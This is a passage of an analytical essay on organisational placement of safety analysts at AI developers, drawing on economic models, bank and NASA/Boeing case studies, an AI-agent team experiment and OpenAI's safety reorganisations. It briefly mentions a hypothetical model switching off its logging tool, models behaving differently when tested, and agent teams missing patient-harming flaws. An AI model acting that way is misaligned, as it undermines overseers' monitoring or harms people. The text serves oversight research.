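Finally, an analyst close to the decision knows which question the company is deciding. A careful report on whether a model is "safe" may be no help to executives who have already settled on a release and are choosing whether to include the programming tools. Similarly, an analyst who sits beside the negotiators of a contract hears which terms are still open. Kendall complained that Kent's analysts would never consider alternatives to existing policy, and analysts can't easily consider alternatives they don't know about.

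### What closeness can do to the advice

The simplest argument for distance is about incentives. If a team earns its bonus by shipping a model on time, a tester on that team loses money by finding a reason to delay. Even without the bonus, the tester faces pressure from colleagues who have worked weekends for the launch and from the manager who writes the annual review. A tester whose pay and promotion are decided outside the team loses less by reporting bad news and is therefore more likely to report it promptly and plainly.

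But people can also mislead themselves through motivated reasoning, examining an unwelcome result much harder than a welcome one. The training team in the invented example relaxed after 50 clean runs that proved very little. If those runs had gone badly, somebody would surely have asked for more. A rule against lying does little to prevent this, because nobody needs to lie for it to happen. A tester from outside the team has less reason to stop at a convenient point.

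Distance doesn't remove an analyst's interests, though. A separate safety unit that has to justify its budget may prefer findings that sound alarming, and any analyst with shares in the company gains from a successful launch wherever they sit. Moving a unit to a different floor from the launch team also adds little independence if the unit still depends on the head of research for computing time.

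As a partial solution, Davis proposed that CIA analysts spend a year or two in a policy unit, doing its normal work, and then return to analysis. He also proposed stays of a week or even a day, provided that nobody passed off the analyst's policy work as an intelligence assessment. At an AI developer, that condition would mean that someone who helped prepare a launch didn't also sign the assessment of it.

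### Formal and real authority

A launch committee can have the right to refuse a model and still approve whatever the research team proposes. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In their model, real authority depends on who knows more.

A superior has the right to choose among projects, and a subordinate investigates them and proposes one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise that probability by working harder. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because his aims partly overlap with hers and she would do worse by picking blindly. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

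Suppose a busy executive formally decides on every proposal from the head of research, but has only a 20 per cent chance of understanding each one. The head of research has an 80 per cent chance. The executive makes a real choice in 20 per cent of cases. In another 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), only the head of research understands the proposal, and he gets his way. In the remaining 16 per cent, neither understands it and there is no project.

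She accepts proposals she can't check because she expects to gain from them, not out of laziness. Her expected gain, leaving aside the cost of her own effort, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project and *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. With *α* at 0.5, she can expect 0.52*B*, compared with 0.2*B* if she rejected every proposal she couldn't check herself.

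Aghion and Tirole found several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and AI developers have at least two of them. Executives who supervise many units have little time for each, and urgent decisions leave little time to investigate. In the urgent version of the model, the superior investigates only after receiving the proposal, while the product is already becoming obsolete. The shorter the product's life, the less thoroughly she checks. With major AI releases only a few months apart, a thorough check can seem not worth the delay.

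This is why an analyst's access can matter more than a right to block. An analyst who reports to the executive and has read the logs raises *E*, so the executive has a real choice more often. A risk officer who has a veto but no access to the logs depends on the head of research as much as the executive did without the analyst.

But the veto still has some value. The paper's main model assumes that the superior would rather have any project the subordinate might propose than none. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole also consider a case in which one of the candidate projects would harm her. If the subordinate can prove what he knows, an uninformed superior can refuse everything until he shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. A safety case works in much the same way. This variant seems to fit decisions about an AI model that might cause severe harm better than the main one does, though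 the veto only helps if the person who holds it can check the proof and is willing to delay a launch.

In the model, more supervision also reduces initiative, because subordinates investigate less when they expect a well-informed superior to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its superiors are somewhat overloaded, because a busy boss can credibly promise not to interfere. That may be sensible when the worst outcome is a mediocre product, but it would be a poor way to handle an AI model that could help someone build a weapon.

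The subordinate may also hold back information that would make the superior's own investigation easier. He shares it only if he expects to gain more from her being well informed than from getting his own way, so he keeps it to himself when their aims are far apart. A research team that responds slowly to an auditor's request for logs, and provides only the logs it considers relevant, may be holding back information for the same reason.

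### How much a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't and has slightly different aims. Economists call this setting cheap talk, in which the adviser loses nothing by giving advice and the decision-maker can't verify it.

To apply the model to a release, suppose an adviser knows how ready a new AI system is on a scale from 0 to 1, where every value is equally likely beforehand. The executive wants the breadth of the release to match the readiness exactly. The adviser, whose bonus grows with the launch, wants it broader by an amount *b*. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual breadth and the breadth they wanted.

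Exact reports can't stay reliable here. If the executive believed the reported numbers, an adviser with *b* = 0.05 who knew the readiness to be 0.50 would report 0.55. The executive would learn to subtract 0.05, the adviser would add more to compensate, and the numbers would become meaningless. The adviser can still report broad categories truthfully, because claiming the next category up would make the release broader than even the adviser wants.

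At each boundary, the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring categories, so each category is 4*b* wider than the one below it. The widths must add up to 1, so with *N* categories the narrowest has a width of (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1))/*N*. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this formula to test the honesty of language models as advisers. The narrowest width must be positive, so the largest possible number of distinct messages is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

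With *b* = 0.05, three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, while four give 1.2, so the adviser can send up to three. With *b* = 0.2, two messages give 0.8 and three give 2.4, so the adviser can send up to two. With *b* = 0.3, even two messages give 1.2, so the adviser can send only one, which conveys nothing because it is the same in every case.

| Gap in aims (*b*) | Distinct messages | Readiness that each message covers | Reduction in the executive's expected squared error |
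|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0–1 | 0% |

The middle row is the most worrying. The adviser still warns the executive about the least ready tenth of models, so the arrangement appears to work, but a model with a readiness of 0.15 gets the same "go ahead" as a finished one. The executive can't tell them apart and treats both as 0.55. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the warning disappears too. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) lists the corresponding limits for three and four messages as 1/12 and 1/24, so even fairly small differences in aims remove a good deal of detail. These are also the best cases, because there is always an equilibrium in which the executive ignores the adviser altogether.

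In this model, the size of the gap between the adviser's aims and the executive's matters, regardless of its direction. An independent safety unit that wants releases 0.3 narrower than the executive does would convey as little as a salesman who wants them 0.3 broader, because the executive would discount its warnings just as heavily. Moving analysts away from the launch team therefore improves their advice only if it brings their aims closer to those of the person they advise.

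An analyst who wants a launch as much as the head of research does has no reason to mislead him, and may tell him everything. The detail is then lost when the head of research reports to a chief executive or a board with different aims. The board could therefore be badly informed even if people within each team are completely candid with one another.

*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirms the theorem and supplies a correct proof. The model still may not describe a safety team, because it leaves out two things that such teams have.

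Evidence that others can check can make advice harder to distort. A tester can attach transcripts, and an executive can ask someone else to rerun the test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models, dating back to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie about it. In those models, withholding works less well than one might expect. An adviser with excellent results will show them, so silence implies that the results are less than excellent. That gives an adviser with good results a reason to show them too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale until only the worst results stay hidden and everyone can guess what they are.

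That chain depends on the executive knowing that the results exist. In the invented example, the executives did not know that anyone had counted how often the model switched off its logging tool, so they could infer nothing when the one-page summary left the count out. If the company had agreed on a list of tests before anyone ran them, the executives could have asked about the missing count.

The other omission is that advisers and executives usually deal with each other for years, so someone caught exaggerating will have trouble being believed later. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses repeated dealings between patient players. With the same squared losses, the decision-maker responds to honest advice with a compromise between the two sides' wishes, and keeps the larger share of the gain from honesty. Repeated dealings favour closeness, since someone who advises on every launch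 has more of a reputation to lose than a consultant who visits once. But that person also has more goodwill to protect, and may save it for a worse case, as the risk officer in the invented example did.

Even without evidence or a long relationship, the form of the exchange affects how much an adviser reveals. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes other economists' results showing that several rounds of conversation can reveal more than a single report. It also cites a finding that a decision-maker gains by committing to let an arbitrator decide based on the adviser's report. A safety framework that fixes in advance what follows from each test result is a bit like such an arbitrator, if executives can't set it aside when they dislike the result.

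None of these models covers motivated reasoning, because in all of them the adviser knows the truth and chooses how much of it to pass on. An analyst who sincerely but wrongly believes that 50 clean runs are enough would mislead the executive without being dishonest.

### An illustrative sum

A finding helps only if an analyst sees the risk, reports it without softening it, and then persuades those in charge to act. The numbers below are invented. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all three steps succeed.

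| Placement | Risk seen | Reported undiluted | Acted on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the team | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| Apart from the team | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

On these figures, the inside analyst does better despite softening four reports in ten. The outside analyst does better if the chance of an undiluted report inside the team falls below about 0.40 (0.225 ÷ 0.56). If Rovner is right, that could happen at least some of the time. An average of 0.6 might be 0.8 in quiet months and 0.3 just before an announced launch. The inside analyst's overall chance would then be 0.45 in the quiet months and 0.17 before the launch, when the company most needs the finding.

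The separate unit can't match the inside analyst just by being more candid. If it reported every risk without toning any down, its total would rise only to 0.25. To match the analyst, it would have to raise its chance of seeing a risk from 0.5 to about 0.75, which is a reason to use its influence to get logs and early access.

Kent's compromise would combine an insider's view with an outsider's pay. If the team trusted such an analyst no more than any other outsider, the product would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, barely better than the ordinary insider's. If the analyst kept an insider's influence, it would be 0.50. The value of the compromise therefore depends heavily on whether the team still listens to an analyst paid by someone else.

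A company could also have both kinds of analyst. If their failures were independent, at least one would succeed about 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.66 × 0.78). The failures probably wouldn't be independent, since both analysts may rely on the same logs and face the same chief executive. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which waste time and damage credibility, and gives a trivial risk the same weight as a catastrophic one.

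Replacing the invented numbers with real ones would require knowing how often analysts in each position see a risk while the company can still change course. One could start with problems that came to light later, and check who recorded each one first and how long before the decision. This count would miss problems that nobody ever found. Comparisons would also be fair only between similar risks, because a company may send its hardest cases to the independent unit.

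Dilution is easier to measure where records survive. A reviewer can compare the first written version of a finding with the version that reached the decision-makers and look for lower ratings, missing numbers and added reassurance. Banks and spaceflight programmes have left records with evidence of dilution and of how often warnings changed a decision. To measure how often warnings changed a decision, Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates and correcting for self-censorship. A low count may mean that executives take the warnings seriously, or that analysts have stopped sending warnings they expect to be overruled.

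## What do other industries and experiments show about placement?

Nobody has measured how often a well-placed analyst at an AI developer sees a risk, reports it plainly and changes the decision. Banks come closest to providing such a measurement, because many of them do similar work but place their risk staff differently, and all of them publish their losses. Spaceflight and aircraft manufacturing provide only a few cases, but investigators have reconstructed those almost hour by hour.

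### Risk officers at American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks with more powerful risk staff took less risk. They studied the 72 publicly listed companies among the 100 largest US bank holding companies, using filings for 1994 to 2009. For each bank and year, they recorded whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was one of the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with experience in finance, and whether it met more often than average. They combined these six items into an index, using a statistical method that weights each item by how it varies with the others.

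The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was 5.4 per cent lower, which would take the average from 4.7 to about 4.4 per cent. Comparing each bank only with itself over time gave a reduction of 13.2 per cent. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis also had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk was about 11 per cent lower per standard deviation.

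The index comes closer to measuring powers than the other three properties of placement, but it does so only indirectly, through rank and pay. It doesn't record whom the officer reported to, what they could see or when they joined a decision. The pay item measures how much the officer earned, not who set the amount. Banks had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, who included the risk officer in about a fifth of the observations, so Ellul and Yerramilli estimated most of the rest.

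They also tried to separate the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, while higher profits were associated with higher relative pay for the officer. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a significant association with tail risk on its own. The results therefore don't show which of the two a company should copy from the safer banks.

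The obvious objection is reverse causation. A cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and appoint a strong risk officer, who then gets credit for caution that was already there. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade, despite that experience.

Comparing each bank with itself removes any permanent difference in culture, but a bank that becomes more cautious might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. To address this, the researchers needed something that strengthened a bank's risk function without otherwise changing its risk. They used the amount by which other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, and the link with lower tail risk remained. This works only if nothing else common to banks of that size affected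 their later risk, which is hard to verify. Ellul and Yerramilli seem right to conclude that changes in appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, and that appetite and the strength of the risk function probably both matter in practice.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how each bank organized risk management in 2006 with its share returns and return on equity during the crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Returns did not differ significantly depending on whether the officer sat on the executive board or whether the bank had a risk committee.

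This is the most direct evidence on reporting lines, and it rests on 13 banks. Of the 85 banks with reporting details, the risk officer reported to the board at seven and to the chief executive at six, so one unusual bank could shift either group's average a lot. The other 72 had no recorded line to either. Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis the vast majority of banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. Their result therefore implies that banks with a risk officer directly under the chief executive had worse returns than banks whose arrangement was often weaker on paper. That would be odd if seniority were what mattered, and it may just reflect something about those six banks.

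The structures date from 2006, so losses in the crisis can't have caused them. But careful banks may have been more likely to choose a reporting line to the board, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid instrument to correct for such hidden differences. They also measured returns to shareholders, which are not the same as risk. They point out that a strong risk officer might well cost shareholders money in good years.

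Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did significantly worse. The same was true of banks with more directors from finance. They suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholder wealth by taking risks that later went wrong. If so, having a risk officer report directly to the board might not have helped, because the directors wanted the bank to take those risks.

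### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered a better test, because banks above a certain size had to change their structure whether or not they were cautious. The act required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of board members, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, found no evidence that either requirement changed the banks' risk.

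*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes two research designs. The first compared changes in risk at banks that the law forced to add a committee or an officer with changes at banks that already complied. The second compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks just below it. Together they produced 120 estimates, using five measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3 per cent of the estimates and rose significantly in 14 per cent. The other 83 per cent showed no significant effect.

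If the tests used the usual 5 per cent level, chance would produce about three significant results in each direction, so the four or so reductions are not evidence of an effect. The 17 or so increases are more than chance would suggest, but the 120 estimates overlap too much to count as separate tests, and the increases are only weak evidence that risk officers make banks more dangerous.

This evidence is stronger on committees than on officers, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to run the second test. The comparison with banks that already complied is also imperfect, because those banks had chosen their structure freely and may have differed in other ways. An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), reported strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed, but the new posts at banks near the thresholds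 had not caused the fall. Other parts of the act may have had more effect on risk.

On paper, the requirement meant that the chief risk officer had to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. A direct line to the board was associated with better results at seven banks that had one in 2006, but it apparently did little for banks that were required to create one.

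The two sets of results can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the status of risk staff, while Dodd-Frank required only that certain posts exist. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from careless ones. A bank that appoints an officer only to satisfy a regulator can give that person a small budget and ignore the advice, leaving the officer with formal authority but little real authority.

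Sociologists have suggested that appointing a senior risk officer may lead a firm to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) describes how many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century and then greatly increased their holdings of new, complex derivatives. One proposed reason is that the officers wanted to maximise returns for a given amount of risk, which made the derivatives attractive. Pernell, who worked on the same research, adds in a University of Toronto article that other managers may have policed themselves less because they thought somebody else was taking care of risk. The timing fits both explanations but doesn't prove either, because banks that planned to trade more derivatives also had a reason to hire risk officers.

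Officers with the same title can have different roles. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some risk departments that wanted to influence important business decisions as experts, and others that wanted risk measures built into how the bank judged performance. An index of rank and pay would give both kinds of department the same score, although the first depends on being heard before a decision and the second on controlling the numbers the bank later uses to judge people.

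### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters had failed, letting hot gas escape. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C) because cold stiffened the rubber. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice in a teleconference. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and reversed it.

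President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. In its 1986 report, the commission noted that witnesses had testified for many hours without mentioning NASA's safety staff. The safety staff had no part in the decision. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none sat on the team that managed the countdown. The officials who gave the final approval did not know about Thiokol's original advice because the managers at Marshall had not passed it on to them.

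The commission also found that safety offices at two of NASA's centres worked under the organisations whose work they were supposed to check, and that NASA had cut their staff. It recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one that year.

A safety engineer in the teleconference might not have stopped the Challenger launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers and managers saw damage to the O-rings on earlier flights and gradually came to treat it as acceptable. Safety staff who worked among them might have come to accept it too. Thiokol's engineers raised the right concern in the teleconference and still lost the argument, partly because their temperature data were limited.

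The Columbia accident comes closest to testing whether it is enough for safety staff to attend meetings. Insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, again killing seven people. This time safety representatives had attended the meetings at which engineers and managers discussed the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the representatives had gone along with the analysis and its conclusions instead of questioning them.

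The board attributed much of this to money and technical capacity. The shuttle programme paid for the safety work that was supposed to check it, and the safety organisation couldn't do its own detailed analyses. Pressure over cost and schedule could therefore influence safety discussions without anyone intending it. After Challenger, NASA had given its safety office a reporting line to the administrator, but the office didn't gain control of the budget or of the safety staff at the centres.

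The board proposed an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and for deciding every request to waive them, but not for schedule or cost. Headquarters would fund it directly. A programme manager who wanted to fly with a part outside its specification would need approval from someone whose budget didn't depend on the flight.

NASA first set up such an authority under its chief engineer, and later gave it to senior engineers at the centres. Separate lines of authority cover engineering, safety and health. This arrangement is quite close to Sherman Kent's compromise for intelligence analysts, since the engineers work near the programmes but their funding comes from outside them.

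An early test came in June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight after the Columbia accident. The chief engineer and the head of safety declined to approve the launch because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the vehicle, because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials didn't appeal, and the flight went well. That doesn't show Griffin was right, but unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch, he knew about the objections when he made the decision.

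The accident reports are detailed but provide weak statistical evidence. The shuttle flew safely 24 times under much the same arrangements before the Challenger accident, and another 87 times between the two accidents. Investigators interviewed people about the flights that failed, so they couldn't say how often safety staff had prevented problems on the others. People who know the outcome also tend to see a warning as clearer than it was at the time.

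### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

In aircraft certification, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees examine designs and sign findings of compliance on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough specialists to review everything itself. These employees are close to the work and have a formal power that few safety analysts elsewhere have, but their pay and promotion depend on Boeing, which has an interest in the result.

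The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with its technical staff. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit that chose and managed these engineers under the FAA's supervision. Nobody measured candour before and after the change, so it is impossible to tell how much the change affected it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic,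 and it found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

The survey is useful because Boeing conducted it before the crashes, when hindsight could not affect the answers. But it measured perceptions, and "undue pressure" can mean anything from a threat to an impatient email. It also had no comparison group of similar engineers paid by someone else. Some engineers employed by a regulator would probably report pressure too.

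Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees Boeing selects, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. Congress also called for a panel of outside experts, which reviewed thousands of pages of documents and interviewed more than 250 people. Its February 2024 report found that senior management and other employees had quite different views of Boeing's safety culture, and that some staff doubted that it was safe to report a concern.

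The panel thought that Boeing's reorganisation of how the authorised employees are managed had left fewer chances to interfere with them. It still saw room for retaliation through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first. The finding is narrow, but it means that an engineer with a protected right to refuse a signature can still get a smaller raise for reasons that nobody writes down.

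In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that an authorised employee had found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that an employee outside the unit had pressed that person to approve it anyway so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. The alleged violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, well after the new law. In the same month as it proposed the fines, the FAA gave Boeing back a limited right to issue final airworthiness certificates for some aircraft. The FAA and Boeing issue them in alternate weeks, so the FAA has some chance of noticing if suspiciously few problems are reported in Boeing's weeks.

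### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can use AI agents to approximate an experiment they can't run on a real company, which is to repeat the same work with the safety staff in another department. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. The team had a manager that split the job into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. The researchers then changed who was responsible for safety and compared the results. They used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

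In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

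With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the ordinary team scored 59 percentage points below the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 and 1 for the remaining two. The second job was a program to recommend news articles, with a safety score that fell as more misinformation appeared among the recommendations. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer that tested a model alone, or in a team on one task, would have poorly predicted how a team would behave on another task.

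Several sensible arrangements didn't reliably help. The researchers added reviewers, with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In separate versions, they told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety or to escalate concerns to the manager. They also tried naming one coder as safety lead, with a duty to check the finished system and permission to change any file. In another version, they had the manager write down the system's safety requirements before the work began. The table gives the average gain over the ordinary team, across all five models, for the arrangements the researchers analysed in most detail.

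| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain in safety score (points) | News: gain in safety score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Naming a safety lead worked as well as using a single agent on the sepsis job but had almost no effect on the news job. Combining the lead with the document worked best among the teams on both jobs, though it closed only about two-thirds of the gap on the news job. The case for naming a safety lead is therefore weaker than the sepsis results alone suggest.

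Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders kept to their own parts, and often nobody ran the complete program on real patient records. Another Claude model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, seen harm and tried to fix it. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the safety lead's gain on the sepsis job shrank from 26 points to 6. This evidence is only suggestive, because they assigned the arrangements at random but not the behaviours. On the news job, the same behaviours explained little of the gap.

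The coders who all shared responsibility were also told to fix any safety problem they saw, in anyone's part of the program, so permission to act wasn't enough. The lead's advantage seems to have come from being the only agent whose job was to look at the whole system. Pernell worries that a senior risk post makes everyone else relax. In the sepsis experiment, the other agents could relax without much harm because the lead could test and repair everything, but a chief risk officer at a large bank can't do that for every trading desk.

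In a third set of tests, larger teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead sat outside the normal chain of delegation, which is the closest the experiment comes to a separate safety unit. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams that had this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. But a Claude model also graded the proposals, and the gap was smaller or absent with most of the other models.

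A high safety score doesn't necessarily mean a good decision. A program that treated every patient for sepsis would score 100 per cent on safety and cost four times the budget. The researchers used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as their target, which is reasonable for studying teams, but that balance may not be the right one.

The experiment is weak evidence about people for a more basic reason. The agents were copies of one model with no salary, career or colleagues to keep on good terms with, and by design none of them had a goal that conflicted with the team's. An agent that is told it has authority over safety gets it, because the other agents follow instructions too. A person with the same title may find that colleagues ignore them. The experiment can show how work gets missed among people who all mean well, but not what happens when one of them loses a bonus by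 speaking up.

### What transfers to AI developers

The lesson that applies best to AI developers is that putting safety staff in meetings or giving them titles is easy but may not help much. Columbia had safety staff in the meetings, and the banks under Dodd-Frank had risk officers, but neither arrangement brought much visible benefit. The Columbia staff lacked the ability to do their own analysis with their own money. At an AI developer, that would mean having computing time and model access that the team preparing the launch can't take away in a busy week. The bank studies give little direct support for this, because none of them measured whether risk staff could run their own tests.

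Boeing's experience applies most directly to people who must sign off on something, such as a tester who certifies that a safeguard works. A rule that protects their sign-off needs to be paired with one that covers their pay reviews and how they are treated in layoffs. An AI developer could do this fairly easily by keeping anyone with a launch target out of both decisions. Removing the effect of company shares would be harder.

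The size of any benefit doesn't transfer to AI companies. A 13 per cent reduction in the tail risk of a bank's shares has no equivalent for a model that might help someone attack a computer network. Bank shares have a price every day, and there are enough banks to compare, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable models and they reorganise often. A bank's shareholders also lose money when its loans go bad, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. An AI company's board might therefore have less reason to listen to its risk officer than a bank's board does, unless it must put something else ahead of the shareholders, as OpenAI's directors must on safety questions.

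Safety staff in these industries also had more outside authority or physical evidence to support them. Boeing's authorised engineers apply legal standards for a regulator that can withdraw the power it delegated, and large banks have government examiners on site. An AI safety analyst more often has to argue from the company's own framework, which the company can rewrite. The engineers who worried about Challenger could point to damaged O-rings recovered from earlier flights. An analyst who suspects that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested may have no comparable physical evidence, and so depends more on access to the training records and on the trust of the people who keep them.

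The agent experiment may be most useful for organizing teams of AI agents. A developer that has such teams write or test its software can easily try a safety lead and a written specification and measure the result on its own tasks. It should include tasks like the news recommender, on which the lead alone made almost no difference.

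## What did OpenAI's reorganisations from 2023 to 2026 change?

At the end of 2023, OpenAI had three main safety teams with their own leaders. By August 2026, its safety teams answered to one person, whose boss ran both research and safety. OpenAI argues that this gives safety staff an earlier say in launches. Critics think it leaves them less able to stop one. Both claims could be true, because safety staff could be consulted earlier and still have less power to block a launch. Neither claim is easy to test from outside the company.

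The Safety Systems team worked on how OpenAI's models behave, for instance by training them with rewards for following written rules. Preparedness tracked catastrophic risks from new models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Superalignment studied how to build AI systems smarter than people without losing control of them. The table below also includes two smaller groups, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

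| Date | Change | Who led before | Who led after | What became of staff and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | End of Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Research managers | Both leaders left; the other researchers joined the wider research arm |
| July 2024 | New head of Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Mądry moved to work on AI reasoning |
| October 2024 | End of AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | The chief economist, for part of the work | Brundage left; other teams absorbed the rest |
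| Late 2024 | New head of Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | Johannes Heidecke | Weng left; the team carried on |
| By April 2025 | Preparedness without a single head | Candela | Leaders of several teams | Candela moved to healthcare applications |
| Early 2026 | End of Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | Heads of other teams | Seven staff moved; Achiam became chief futurist |
| July 2026 | Merger of safety and research | Heidecke | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese | Heidecke left; the safety teams moved under Glaese |
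| End of July 2026 | Change at Preparedness, whose nature is in dispute | Dylan Scandinaro | Three risk leads under Jain | Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI |

Public accounts of most of these teams name the leader but not the leader's boss, so the table can't show every reporting line. It does show how quickly the leaders changed. Of the nine people in the "before" column, six left OpenAI and three moved to other work there.

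### Superalignment and its computing power

When OpenAI created the Superalignment team in 2023, it publicly pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to the team, a large commitment because computing is the company's main expense. Lawfare describes the team's job as solving the alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what people intend) before a highly dangerous and uncontrollable system arrived.

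Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. There seems to be no public figure for how much the team did get, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. The shortfall also depends on what the promised 20 per cent was a share of. If OpenAI quadrupled its computing power after 2023, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 5 per cent of the new total, while a pledge that also covered later purchases would entitle the team to four times as much. A promise spread over several years could also look broken after one year even if OpenAI meant to keep it.

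Whichever reading is right, the pledge gave the team a claim on paper to computers that other people also wanted, which Aghion and Tirole would call formal authority. The team's real authority over its research depended on whether it could use those computers when it needed them.

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had led the team, so he knew how the company treated its requests. But he had also lost an argument about priorities, which may have affected how he described the company.

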